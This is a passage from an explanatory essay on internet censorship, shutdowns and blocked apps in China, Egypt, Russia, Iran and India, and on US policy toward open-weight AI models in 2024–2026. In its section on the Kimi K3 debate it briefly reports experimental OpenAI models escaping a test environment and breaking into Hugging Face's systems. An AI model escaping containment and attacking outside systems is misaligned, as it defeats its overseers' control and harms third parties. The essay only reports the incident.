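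A larger uncertainty is whether one district can represent China. The researchers looked for similar accounts in 100 other counties and found that cheerleading made up 64 per cent of those accounts' posts. When they asked the owners of suspected accounts whether they wrote for the government, 59 per cent of those who replied said yes, compared with 57 per cent of known government writers and 19 per cent of other users. These checks support the finding about what the posts contain much better than they support the national total.

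### Fear, friction and flooding

Margaret Roberts, one of the three researchers, divided the methods of online control into three kinds in her doctoral dissertation, *Fear, Friction, and Flooding* (Roberts, 2014). Fear means punishing people for what they say. Friction means making information harder to reach by blocking or slowing a website, deleting posts or reordering search results. Flooding means burying information under other material.

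Fear deters only people who know about the threat, and threatening everyone would draw attention to the forbidden material. In Asia Experts Forum's *Molly Roberts on Censored* (2020), Roberts says that the Chinese government directs fear particularly at journalists and prominent social media users. Friction and flooding can affect everyone else without their noticing. In *China is weaponizing online distraction*, an interview with Farrell, she explains that most internet users are impatient, so a small difference in convenience can greatly change what they read.

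A low barrier can be enough to keep most people from a blocked news site. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that reaching the site takes ten minutes of effort. Of 100 people, 5 would spend up to an hour on it, 10 would spend up to 15 minutes, and 85 would not spend even one minute. The barrier stops 85 people, and one five times as high would stop only ten more. But if a crisis made 40 of the 85 willing to spend 15 minutes, the original barrier would stop only 45.

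*Segment and Rule* (Heo and Zerbini, 2026) presents a formal model of this idea. The regime sets how hard it is to reach censored content, and each citizen decides whether to make the effort. When access is only slightly difficult, the public divides into people who see the content and people who do not. Gaps in the firewall may therefore be deliberate, although a model cannot establish that Chinese officials left them to divide the public.

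Chen and Yang recruited 1,800 university students in Beijing and gave a randomly chosen group free access to the uncensored internet for 18 months. Nearly half of that group never used it. Among students given access but no further encouragement, fewer than 5 per cent used it to read foreign news, according to *Does Bypassing Internet Censorship in China Change Individual Beliefs, Attitudes, and Behaviors?*, a summary by SCCEI, a research centre at Stanford University. The summary gives the final sample as about 1,400.

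Over four months, some students also received newsletters about foreign news sites and then quizzes with small cash prizes. Their time on the Chinese edition of The New York Times rose from almost nothing to 5.6 minutes a week, and they kept reading foreign news after the prizes stopped. About 23 per cent of these newly exposed students later paid to keep their access. Chen and Yang argue that fear cannot have been the main obstacle, because a few quizzes would not have removed it. The students had apparently underestimated how much they would value uncensored news.

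Reading it changed their opinions. SCCEI reports that the newly exposed students had 21 per cent less trust in the government and were 64 per cent more likely to plan graduate study abroad. The news spread slowly to others. If a student who actively read foreign news knew about a censored event, a roommate was 12.7 percentage points more likely to answer a question about it correctly.

The result recalls the East Germans who watched West German television mainly for entertainment. In Beijing, however, the researchers could separate access from interest, and found that access alone changed little. Students in the capital are not typical of China, but their lack of interest is more striking because they are educated and students have often led protests.

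### When a block backfires

On September 29, 2014, three days after large protests began in Hong Kong, China suddenly blocked the photo-sharing service Instagram. Roberts and Will Hobbs used posts tagged with locations in mainland China to see how users reacted. In their sample, the number of people posting each day fell by nearly half, from 6,368 to 3,376, while the rest found a way past the firewall.

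People who got past the firewall to use Instagram could also reach other blocked sites. New Twitter accounts in mainland China rose by more than 600 per cent in a day. The new users mostly followed entertainers and athletes, but Chinese-language news and political accounts gained followers too. Views of blocked Chinese Wikipedia pages also jumped, including pages about the Tiananmen Square crackdown of 1989. Twitter use did not jump in Hong Kong, where Instagram still worked, so the Instagram block probably explains the rise better than interest in the protests does.

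Hobbs and Roberts estimated that 8 to 16 million people kept using Instagram. The range depends on a guess about how many people had used it before the block, and people who post and tag photographs are probably keener than the average user. The mechanism is more convincing than the estimate. People who would not have spent ten minutes getting past the firewall for political news did so to keep using Instagram, and could then read political news with no extra effort. Roberts calls this the "Achilles heel" of friction in APARC's *China's Great Firewall Is Built on Friction-based Censorship, Says Margaret Roberts*, a report of a talk at Stanford. The government kept Instagram blocked, and in 2017 it began a campaign against unlicensed services for getting past the firewall.

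A much larger failure of control followed a fire that killed ten people in an apartment building in Ürümqi, the capital of Xinjiang, on November 24, 2022. Many of the city's residents had spent more than three months under Covid restrictions. Many Chinese people believed that barriers had trapped the victims, but officials denied this. Within days, crowds were protesting in Shanghai, Beijing and other cities, often holding up blank sheets of paper, and some in Shanghai called on President Xi Jinping to resign. Videos spread on Chinese platforms faster than censors could delete them.

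These protests are evidence against the claim that deletion reliably prevents collective action. They are easier to reconcile with Roberts's account, because friction works on people who do not care much, and hundreds of millions of people had experienced lockdowns themselves and did not need a foreign website to learn about them. The state then turned to fear. Police filled the protest sites, checked phones and detained participants, and the demonstrations ended within about a week. On December 7 the government dropped most of its Covid restrictions. It is unclear how much the protests contributed, because the virus was already spreading despite the restrictions and the economy was suffering.

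Control has become tighter in some places since then. Measurements published in 2025 showed that Henan, a province of nearly 100 million people, had been running its own internet filter since at least 2023. Over the test period, Henan's filter blocked several times as many web domains as the national one. If other provinces copy it, people's access to information will depend more on where in China they live.

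### What the state gained

China got most of the growth that, according to the dictator's dilemma, an autocrat would have to give up. In 2024 online sales made up more than a quarter of its retail sales of consumer goods. Alibaba and Tencent grew from small internet firms in the late 1990s into two of the world's largest technology companies. The firewall probably helped some Chinese firms by keeping out foreign rivals, and in 2016 the US government listed it as a barrier to trade. But it also deprived scientists and exporters of easy access to foreign services that their competitors used every day, and nobody can observe how the Chinese economy would have grown without it.

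The party also gained information. King and colleagues suggest that the central government can learn from open complaints which local officials are corrupt or incompetent, and replace them before anger spreads. This reduces the problem Wintrobe identified, that repression hides discontent from the ruler. It also gives the leadership a practical reason to tolerate posts like the one about Yulin.

The direct costs were modest for a country of China's size. King and colleagues estimated from their supplier's advice that companies employed 50,000 to 75,000 censors at their own expense. China fits the last row of the earlier table, in which the ruler lets a technology in with filters.

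### Why the early prediction failed

Clinton was repeating a common view. The American programmer John Gilmore had said in 1993 that "the Net interprets censorship as damage and routes around it". Internet traffic can take another path when one fails, but every lawful path out of China went through a gateway that the state controlled. Officials could also censor Chinese social media even though it was spread over more than a thousand sites in 2011, because each site had an owner they could identify and a business they could close.

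The party needed only to keep most people from trying to get past its controls and to stop the rest from organising. By that standard, the controls have succeeded for more than two decades, with a serious failure in 2022. Optimists tended to ask whether a determined person could get past them, which was always possible, as it was in the Soviet Union. China Books Review's *Behind the Great Firewall* says the belief that the internet would free China "has been proven wrong so far".

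China's internet controls depend on low demand for foreign news. Chen and Yang used their results to simulate wider access among Chinese students. In the simulation, giving many more students free access changed little. When every student also received the encouragement used in the experiment, enough of them read and passed on foreign news for sensitive information to reach the entire student population.

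## Internet shutdowns and blocked apps

China could keep the internet running and delete content it disliked because it had controlled the cables from the start and made websites police their users. A government that lacks such a system, or whose system fails in a crisis, can still order telecom companies to stop carrying traffic. This takes little preparation, but it blocks bank payments as well as calls to protest.

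### What a government can switch off

The measures that people call shutdowns differ in how much they stop and whose cooperation they need.

| Measure | What users notice | Chokepoint | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full shutdown | They cannot reach the global internet at all | Internet providers and international connections | Iran, January 2026 |
| Regional or mobile shutdown | Mobile data stops in one area, often while fixed lines still work | Mobile operators | Russian regions since May 2025 |
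| Throttling | Everything is too slow to use | Operators' equipment for managing traffic | Togo, 9 am to midnight daily, July to September 2025 |
| Service block | One app or website stops working | Filters at internet providers, app stores or the service's own company | Nepal, September 2025 |

A full shutdown can work in two ways. In the first, internet providers withdraw their routing announcements, which list the addresses they can deliver traffic to, and their customers are cut off from the global internet. *A Comparative Look at Internet Shutdowns in Iran* (2026), from the outage-measurement project IODA, calls this a "blunt force" tool. The second is whitelisting, in which the announcements stay up but filters let through only approved sites or users.

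Satellite internet bypasses national operators, so governments have targeted the dishes. *Rising Repression Meets Global Resistance* (Rosson and Anthonio, 2026), the annual count by the digital rights group Access Now, records 14 shutdowns of satellite internet in 2025, up from four in 2024. In Myanmar, the military and its opponents closed cafés that used Starlink's satellite service, arrested dish owners and confiscated equipment. Iran made unauthorised use of Starlink a crime, with a possible death sentence for users who intend to act against the regime. Like Romania's typewriter decree, these measures target the machine and its owner.

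A shutdown would also cut people off from AI models on a hosting firm's computers, but not from open-weight models already saved on their laptops.

### The count for 2025

Access Now recorded at least 313 shutdowns in 52 countries in 2025, its highest total so far, after 304 in 2024. Myanmar had 95, India 65, Pakistan 20, Russia 19, Iran 11 and Tanzania eight. Armed conflict was the most common trigger, with 125 shutdowns in 14 countries. Protests and political instability triggered 64, elections 12 and school exams 11. Some governments cut access during exams to prevent cheating. The categories overlap, and six of the election shutdowns also involved protests. The total includes 94 blocks of communication platforms.

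Shutdown counts are a poor measure of how much access people lost. Access Now counts each exam period as one shutdown, so Iraq's six exam shutdowns cover 36 nationwide interruptions and 16 more in its Kurdistan region. Russia's 19 shutdowns include two Ukrainian cyberattacks on Russian providers but leave out most of the hundreds or thousands of mobile outages that Access Now was still checking. Counts also depend on definitions. Internet Society's *Are Congo and Uganda Election-related Internet Shutdowns a Sign of Things to* (2026) counts only three election shutdowns in 2025, while Access Now counts 12.

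### Egypt, January 2011

Protests against President Hosni Mubarak began on January 25, 2011. Egypt had no system for filtering the web. Dunn's *Unplugging a Nation* describes an escalation from controlling content to blocking platforms to cutting the infrastructure. The government blocked Twitter and Facebook first. Early on January 28 it ordered internet and mobile phone companies to shut down, and nearly all Egyptian networks soon withdrew their routing announcements. Phone service returned the next day, but text messages and the internet stayed off for five days, according to MERIP's *Revolution and Counter-Revolution in the Egyptian Media* (2011). The OECD estimated the direct cost at $90 million or more, excluding lost business in tourism and call centres.

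The shutdown did not keep Mubarak in power. By six that evening the crowds had overwhelmed the police, and the army had replaced them. He left office on February 11.

Hassanpour (2017), in *Decentralization of Revolutionary Unrest*, argues that the shutdown spread the protests. Until then they had centred on Tahrir Square, but on January 28 they broke out all over Cairo. Slee (2011) reviews an earlier version of the study, which counted eight separate protests in the city that day and explained them with a model of social networks in which each person joins a protest once enough of the people around them have joined, and a shutdown changes who those people are.

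Suppose, with invented numbers, that people go out to protest if at least a quarter of the contacts they hear from are protesting. A woman who hears from 20 people online, three of whom are protesting, stays at home. When the network goes down, she hears only from six neighbours, two of whom are protesting, and she goes out. But a man with six protesters among his 20 online contacts and none among his neighbours would go out only while the network worked. The model therefore better explains why protests might move to new places than why they would grow. Hassanpour adds that the shutdown angered people who had taken no interest in politics and forced people to go outside to learn what was happening.

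Slee found the argument possible but was not convinced, and there are good reasons to doubt it. Activists had already called a large protest for January 28, a Friday, when worshippers gather at mosques across the city. MERIP describes a protesters' guide with instructions for gathering and converging on a location, so some of the separate crowds may have been planned. Evidence from a single day in one city also can't show what would have happened if the network had stayed on. The case shows that a shutdown can fail to stop a protest, but not that this shutdown caused the protest to spread.

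### Russia from 2018 to 2026

When Russia first tried to block a messaging app, it lacked the equipment to do so. In April 2018 a Moscow court ordered a block on Telegram, which had refused to give the security service the means to decrypt users' messages. Internet providers had to block Telegram's IP addresses, but Telegram kept moving to new ones rented from Amazon and Google. The regulator, Roskomnadzor, blocked more than 15 million addresses, which cut off unrelated shops and online services. The cost to those businesses is unclear. Most Russians who wanted Telegram could still use it, and government bodies continued to post there. Roskomnadzor lifted the block in June 2020.

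A 2019 Russian law required internet providers to install filtering equipment that the regulator, Roskomnadzor, controls directly. The equipment can recognise an app by the pattern of its traffic, even after the app moves to a new IP address. In March 2026, Access Now listed 11 platforms as blocked nationwide, including WhatsApp, Telegram, Signal and YouTube.

The government also wants Russians to use Max, a state-backed messenger. In July 2026 the main mobile carriers agreed not to charge for data used on it, according to The Moscow Times' *Russian Mobile Carriers Waive Data Fees for State-Backed Max Messenger* (2026). England's stamp duty had also used price, but to make unwelcome newspapers expensive. Critics warn that the state could use Max to track people, which its owner, VK, denies.

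Mobile internet shutdowns became common in Russia in May 2025. Officials mostly justify them as a defence against Ukrainian drones, but Rosson and Anthonio note that many happened in places without drone attacks, and that drones do not strictly need mobile internet. Top10VPN estimated that shutdowns cost Russia about $12 billion in 2025. The site has a commercial interest in the subject because it reviews virtual private networks (VPNs), which get round blocks by routing connections through servers elsewhere. The Irish Times' *‘Nothing works’* (2026) describes Russians going back to cash and paper maps, and complaints from regional governors and pro-war reporters who rarely criticise the state.

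President Vladimir Putin's approval rating fell from 75.1 per cent in February 2026 to 65.6 per cent in April, according to a state pollster cited in Reuters' *Kremlin tightens web controls as Russians rely on VPNs and multiple phones* (2026). Rising prices, taxes and weariness with the war probably contributed, so the effect of the restrictions is unknown. Russians responded mainly by evading the restrictions. They downloaded the five most popular VPNs 9.2 million times from Google's app store in March, 14 times as often as a year earlier. One interior designer told Reuters that she turned on a VPN for WhatsApp, turned it off to buy a train ticket because the railway's website rejects VPN users, and kept Max on a second phone.

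The stronger filter has not stopped Russians from using the apps either. WhatsApp's Russian audience on Android phones grew by 1.7 per cent in July and 4.4 per cent in August, its first growth since the blocks began, then fell by 0.5 per cent in September. Telegram's rose from 91 million to 114 million over the same period, according to CNews' *Впервые с начала блокировок число российских пользователей WhatsApp рвануло вверх* (2026). As with China's Instagram block, people who get a VPN to talk to friends can also use it to read banned news.

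### Iran's longer and more selective shutdowns

Iran has shut down the internet often enough for its methods to show a clear trend.

| Shutdown | Trigger | What stopped | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2019 | Protests over fuel prices | Almost all access to the global internet | About 5 days |
| Autumn 2022 | Protests over Mahsa Amini's death in custody | Mobile internet, at night | About 100 hours over two weeks |
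| June 2025 | War with Israel | The global internet, except approved uses | About 4 days |
| January 2026 | Protests over the cost of living | The global internet and, at first, much of the domestic network | About 20 days |
| February 28 to May 26, 2026 | War with the United States and Israel | The global internet, except for approved users | 88 days |

In 2019 the government relied mainly on withdrawing routing announcements. The 2022 curfews left fixed lines connected, which limited the economic damage. From 2025 the government used whitelisting, supported by the National Information Network, a domestic internet that carries local services when foreign connections are down. The January 2026 shutdown was cruder in one respect, because it initially took down this network too. IODA cites a report that the government had acted in a hurry. Within ten days the government was restoring approved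 services.

During the longest shutdown, senior Iranian officials had special SIM cards with access to the global internet, and the government later gave them to people in some professions, according to the Associated Press' *Iranians are back online after a monthslong shutdown but face heavy restrictions* (2026). Ordinary users in Tehran at times paid about $7.50 per gigabyte, roughly a hundred times the usual price. The government was trying to escape the dictator's dilemma by giving access only to people whose work it needed.

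The shutdown was expensive and only partly successful. A member of Iran's Chamber of Commerce estimated direct losses at $30–40 million a day and indirect losses at about twice that. Over 88 days, direct losses would total about $3 billion, though they are hard to separate from the damage done by air strikes and a port blockade. About 10 million Iranians have jobs that depend on the internet. The government called the shutdown a military necessity, but *Iran's Two-Wave Internet Blackout*, by the Iranian-American advocacy group NIAC, notes that it outlasted the ceasefire of April 8. It continued for nearly seven more weeks, which suggests that the government also feared unrest.

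ACLED's *Has Iran really restored internet access?* (2026) reported in June that connections were extremely slow after access returned and that many apps remained restricted. In September Mohammad Reza Aref, Iran's first vice-president, said that filtering weakened the state's security because so many people used VPNs to avoid it, according to Vesti.az's *Власти Ирана раскритиковали блокировки интернета*.

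### Do shutdowns help governments kill?

The January 2026 protests ended in a massacre. By February 12 a US-based rights group had confirmed 7,002 deaths, including members of the security forces, and was investigating another 11,730. Access Now calls the shutdown a clear effort to hide these abuses. The shutdown made the abuses harder to document, but the killings and more than 50,000 arrests could have ended the protests without it.

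Anita Gohdes, a political scientist, tested whether the Syrian government used internet outages to conceal killings. In a 2015 article, she compared daily records of killings by the government with nationwide outages between March 2011 and September 2013. The government killed significantly more people around the outages, especially where the army was fighting armed rebels. To estimate how many deaths had gone unrecorded, she compared overlapping lists of victims from several groups. If two independent lists share few names, both have probably missed many deaths. She found no sign that outages increased the share of killings that went unrecorded, and concluded that the outages were more likely part of military operations than an attempt at concealment.

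Her later study, published in 2020, compared regions with different levels of internet access. She used software to sort more than 60,000 reports of killings into targeted and indiscriminate ones. Targeted killings made up a larger share in regions with better access. She argues that a working network lets the state identify and find its opponents, so cutting it off deprives the state of intelligence.

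Neither study proves that shutdowns cause violence. The Syrian government may have cut connections because it was about to attack, and fighting can also destroy cables. Rebel-held areas were more likely both to lose access and to be shelled, and statistical adjustments may not fully separate the two. Iran's whitelisting might let a government keep more of its surveillance during a shutdown, but the government would still lose the ability to monitor the people it had disconnected.

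### India and other elected governments

India had by far the most internet shutdowns of any country between 2019 and 2025, according to the Internet Society's *Shutdown Trends from 2019 to 2025* (2026), so autocracy alone cannot explain shutdowns. India had 65 shutdowns in 2025, its lowest total since 2017, and they affected 12 states and territories. Myanmar had more shutdowns than India for the second year in a row.

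Most Indian shutdowns are local cuts to mobile data, ordered by state officials during protests, religious holidays or violence between communities. Officials usually say they want to stop rumours from starting a riot. Rumours about child kidnappers on WhatsApp did lead to several lynchings in 2018. The police can't delete a message from an encrypted chat, but they can have a district's mobile data switched off within hours. The Indian Council for Research on International Economic Relations estimated that shutdowns cost the country about $3 billion between 2012 and 2017.

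Courts have limited governments' power to shut down the internet but have not ended it. When India revoked the autonomy of Jammu and Kashmir in August 2019, it cut off phones and the internet there. The Supreme Court ruled in January 2020 that the government could not suspend the internet indefinitely and had to publish its orders. Slow mobile internet returned that month, but the government did not restore fast mobile data across the territory until February 2021. In late December 2025, officials there banned unauthorised VPNs for two months, and police reportedly penalised around 800 users, in some cases after searching their phones.

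In a 2019 study, Jan Rydzak, then a researcher at Stanford University, examined whether internet shutdowns calm unrest in India. He matched daily records of protests and shutdowns across India's states in 2016 and tracked protest over the next few days. Violent protest increased during shutdowns, while the effect on peaceful protest was inconsistent. Shutdowns did not reliably reduce protest over several days in any version of the analysis. Rydzak argues that a peaceful march needs more coordination than a riot, so losing the network pushes people towards violence.

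Officials may cut the internet where they expect trouble. If they predict well, violence will follow shutdowns even when the shutdowns do nothing or prevent something worse. Comparing consecutive days does not solve this problem, because officials may know things that the protest records do not include. But the Indian government has no better evidence. In 2021, a parliamentary committee complained that the responsible ministries kept no central record of shutdowns and had not studied whether they worked.

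Other elected governments have used shutdowns and blocks. Panama cut internet and mobile phone access in one province for nearly two weeks in June 2025 during protests over pensions. Albania announced a one-year ban on TikTok after one teenager killed another. In the United States, TikTok was unavailable for 14 hours in January 2025 under a law that the Supreme Court had upheld on national security grounds. It returned after Donald Trump, then president-elect, promised to delay enforcement.

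On September 4, 2025, Nepal's government blocked 26 social media platforms that had not complied with a new registration rule. Mass protests against the ban followed, and soon they were also about corruption. The government lifted the ban on September 8, but by then it could no longer control the protests. More than 75 people died in the unrest, and the prime minister resigned within days.

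## Open-weight AI in the United States

A shutdown doesn't stop saved models from working, so a government that wants to restrict open-weight models has to either act before the developer publishes them or restrict the companies that host and use them afterwards. The US government considered both options between 2024 and 2026. By early December 2026, it had made one company withdraw two closed models for 19 days and had tightened its chip controls, but it had not banned private use of any open-weight model.

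### From encouragement to the first restrictions

In July 2024 NTIA advised against restricting open weights for the time being. It had assessed their "marginal risk", the danger that open models add to what people can already do with closed models, search engines and textbooks, and found too little evidence to justify a restriction. It also recommended that the government keep testing models and stay ready to act, so its advice could change as models became more capable.

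Fear of China prompted the next change in policy. On January 13, 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls for the Commerce Department, issued a rule covering advanced chips and model weights, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*. The rule required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. It exempted published weights because BIS judged that the benefits of open release outweighed the risks for the moment. It also exempted any closed model weaker than the best open one, since nobody would have reason to smuggle a model when a better one was free. Every stronger open release would therefore have freed more closed models from control, and a developer could have avoided the licence by publishing its model's weights.

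BIS's *AI Diffusion Rule* also warned cloud companies that they might be abetting a violation if they helped a company from outside a list of favoured countries train a model large enough to need a licence.

On May 13, 2025, two days before most companies had to comply, the new Trump administration began to withdraw the rule and told officials not to enforce it. It said the rule burdened American companies and offended the countries it had placed in a second tier. The rule had never restricted open weights, so the withdrawal was not a decision about them.

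That July, the administration's AI Action Plan encouraged American developers to publish weights. DeepSeek's success in January had raised the prospect that the rest of the world would build on Chinese models. As Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel observe in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Washington came to see advanced open models as geostrategically valuable but left their risks largely unaddressed.

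Policy changed again in 2026, when models became good enough at exploiting software flaws to alarm officials. In April Anthropic withheld one such model, Mythos Preview, from general release because of the danger. In June an executive order called for a "voluntary framework" that would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement, but Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) calls the result a licensing system in practice.

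On June 12, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export two closed models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, to any foreign person, inside or outside the United States. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) explains that Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for all customers, including those in allied countries. Both were available again on July 1. The directive went beyond the usual meaning of an export, because customers of a closed model receive its answers but never its weights.

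A letter to one company had stopped two of the world's strongest models, but that approach could not have recalled an open-weight model. The government's reviews apparently exclude open-weight models. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, attributes this exclusion partly to a campaign by the chip maker Nvidia and the newly formed Little Tech Association.

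### The argument over Kimi K3

Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 in mid-July 2026 and promised to publish the weights on July 27. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) reports that independent rankings placed it between first and third in the world. Before the weights were published, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of large-scale covert distillation, which means training a new model on the outputs of another company's model. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that sanctions were "on the table", as was the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign organisations that Americans may not supply without a licence.

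Few people publicly called for a complete ban. Senator Josh Hawley had proposed one on Chinese AI technology in 2025, and an unnamed source told Axios that every three to five months, leading AI companies or their allies lobbied the administration to ban open-weight models. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) critically summarises an economic argument by Dean Ball, head of strategic futures at OpenAI, that open weights discourage investment in the most advanced models and that a world relying on them ends in "full AI communism", with the state providing AI as public infrastructure. The claim about investment is partly persuasive, since a free model that is nearly as good limits what a developer can charge to recover its training costs. But Ball also wrote that distillation could not explain Kimi K3's performance, which weakened the administration's main grievance.

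The security argument was stronger. Users can quickly strip the safeguards from a published model. The UK's AI Security Institute found that the open models of April 2026 were four to seven months behind the best closed ones, so a dangerous ability that a closed developer keeps behind safeguards may be available in an open model without safeguards within a year.

American businesses replied with two letters. On July 22, Y Combinator, which funds start-ups, and 178 other founders and companies wrote that nearly half the founders in a survey of Y Combinator's network used open-weight models in their products. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an industry letter, followed two days later and eventually had more than 230 signatories. They conceded that a developer loses control of weights on release and that modified versions are hard to trace, but they opposed prohibition.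 They argued that attackers will use advanced AI anyway, so defenders need comparable models, and that if everyone relies on a few closed systems, the failure of any one would hurt everyone. They wanted the law to punish unlawful extraction without restricting distillation in general, which developers also use on their own models.

The letter does not mention China, although the threat to Chinese models had prompted it. Many of the signatories had money at stake. Nvidia and AMD sell chips to anyone who runs a model, Amazon and Microsoft rent out computers, and DoorDash was using Chinese models. OpenAI and Google, which mainly sell access to closed models, signed days late, according to Techdirt's *Anthropic Says It’s Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (2026), and Anthropic did not sign.

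Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that the company had never asked for a ban and called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026) reports that he wanted export controls on chips, action against industrial-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently powerful models, open or closed. Techdirt accused the company in a headline of wanting to ban everything that makes open models good. The charge is exaggerated for small models, but for the strongest ones, a test that disregards removable safeguards could amount to a ban, because no open-weight developer can make safeguards permanent.

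An incident that month gave the signatories a good example. Experimental OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with closed models, but the models' safeguards blocked the work because their developers could not tell an investigator from an attacker. The company instead ran GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Zhipu (Z.ai), on its own hardware and reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events in hours.

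### Why no ban had followed by autumn

In July, Uren thought the administration seemed certain to put some Chinese companies on the Entity List for distillation. According to Zhou's *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (2026), the administration had not done so by mid-October, nor had it issued a general policy on distillation.

Adding the companies to the Entity List would have done less than both sides assumed. The list mainly restricts what Americans send to a company, and someone who downloads a public file sends it nothing. SiliconANGLE reports that listing would effectively have barred American companies from using the models without a licence, but Hugging Face used Zhipu's GLM 5.2 when Zhipu was already on the list. Treasury sanctions would go further by forbidding dealings with the company, though it is unclear whether that would cover downloading a free file from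 a third party's website.

The administration has not explained its restraint. The most likely reason is commercial opposition, as it was when the government gave up its encryption controls in 2000. American customers of Chinese models had no good domestic replacement, as even the congressional committees most hostile to those models concluded. There was also a foreign-policy argument against restricting American open models. Just Security, a law and policy journal, warned that shutting down their development would turn the rest of the world towards Chinese ones.

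Closed developers also began to deal with distillation themselves. In October Anthropic announced that it had stopped users from editing the record of a conversation to extract the model's reasoning, cut the quotas of suspected accounts and banned tens of thousands of them. It reported that these measures reduced extractable reasoning by 90 to 99 per cent. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, suggested that such defences made government intervention less urgent. But these defences protect only the companies that adopt them, and Anthropic warned that distillers would move to less protected services.

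### Procurement, hosting and chips

Congress started with the government's own purchases, which it can restrict without needing power over private users. The China FIREWALL Act, which two members of the House of Representatives introduced on October 1, would forbid federal agencies to use or buy Chinese models and any software that relies on them. Section 1651 of the Senate's annual defence bill would apply a similar rule to the Defense Department. The section names ten developers, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI, and also covers "derivative models", which include fine-tuned, compressed and merged versions as well as models trained on a banned model's outputs. A contractor might therefore drop a Chinese model from all its products to avoid keeping two versions. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) describes another bill, which would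 promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones.

On November 20 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on China published the results of a seven-month investigation into Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the Cursor programming tool. The committees compare Chinese models to network equipment from Huawei and ZTE. American carriers bought that equipment because it was cheap, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it. The committees also cite an unnamed American developer's finding that Zhipu's newest model could build complete cyberattacks about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had judged too dangerous to release five months earlier. The developer competes with Zhipu, but the US standards agency separately rated Zhipu's model the most capable open-weight model for cyberattacks so far.

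The committees still did not recommend a general ban. Their 12 recommendations include an American open-weight programme, a bar on Chinese models in federal contract work and in sensitive functions of critical infrastructure, and an "AI bill of materials" showing which models a product contains (Smalley, 2026, *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*).

The government went furthest with chips. Since 2023 it had required a licence to send advanced chips to companies headquartered in China, even at sites outside China, and Greenberg Traurig, a law firm, notes that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) reaffirmed this in May 2026. But a Chinese developer could still rent chips that someone else owned. A January rule (Federal Register, 2026) made some chip licences conditional on the buyer screening its remote users and listing those from China and seven other places. A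 broader rule took effect on November 19. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (November 2026), it requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies.

This rule cannot affect a model that is already public, but it could delay the next one. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (November 2026) cites unnamed sources who said that Moonshot expected the gap between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it lost such access entirely. That estimate would help a company argue against the controls, but it is still the clearest sign that a measure aimed at a few data centres might affect open-weight models more than any order to remove files.

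Congress may write stricter chip controls into law. In July lawmakers had put three measures into the defence bill, as Chow (2026) reported in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*. On December 3 the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, Tim Scott, endorsed them for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, describes his approval as the last one needed and sets out the measures:

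- The AI Overwatch Act would stop sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and address remote access to chips abroad.
- The Chip Security Act would require location tracking or inventory checks for advanced chips shipped overseas.
- The MATCH Act would restrict sales and servicing of the machines that make such chips, and give allies 150 days to align their own rules.

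Congressional leaders had not released the final defence bill by December 4, so none of this was law, and it was unclear whether the bill would include section 1651. Nvidia, with White House support, had successfully lobbied to keep a similar chip measure out of the previous year's bill.

### How a ban could work

Suppose Congress did ban a named open-weight model. The government could enforce the ban in four places, and each would leave something out.

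| Where the ban applies | What the government could order | What would escape |
|---|---|---|
| Hosting sites | Remove the model's files and known derivatives | Foreign sites, file-sharing networks, renamed copies |
| Cloud companies | Stop selling access to the model and check what large customers run | Foreign hosts and private use of rented machines |
| Business users | Certify that no product contains the model | Derivatives whose origin nobody recorded |
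| Individuals | Delete their copies or face prosecution | Most copies on private computers |

Hugging Face would be the easiest target because it is an American company and most users get their models there. Lawfare mentions a proposal to make companies liable for hosting Chinese models. Removing models would achieve little unless it happened early, because downloads are fast. At one gigabit per second, the 1.56 terabytes of Kimi K3 take about three and a half hours, and a 2-gigabyte model for a laptop takes 16 seconds. Once copies exist abroad, the United States would need a national internet filter like China's to stop new downloads.

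Cloud companies matter more for the largest models, which few people can run at home. A firm that advertises access to Kimi K3 is easy to find, but a customer who rents eight chips and loads the model himself is not, because the cloud company normally sees how much computing he buys but not which model he runs. To find him, the company would have to inspect private workloads or question its customers. Just Security objects that export controls on open models would force developers to check who their users are, which would destroy open access and do little about misuse within the United States.

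Business users are the most likely to obey a ban, because they have lawyers, auditors and government contracts, but it is hard to know which models they use. Inspectors who have the weights of both models can compare a fine-tuned model with the original, and much of the two will still match. A model that a company trained from scratch on Kimi K3's answers shares no weights with it, so enforcing section 1651's ban on such derivatives would depend on the company's own training records. The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, asks how a ban would treat a Chinese model that an American start-up has improved, or a derivative hosted in Europe.

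The government has a fairly recent precedent for restricting suppliers but not users. In 2024 the Commerce Department banned the Russian company Kaspersky from selling antivirus software or updates to Americans, but it did not punish people who kept the software. Antivirus software soon becomes useless without updates. An open-weight model keeps working indefinitely, although rival models overtake it, so a similar ban would mainly affect later releases.

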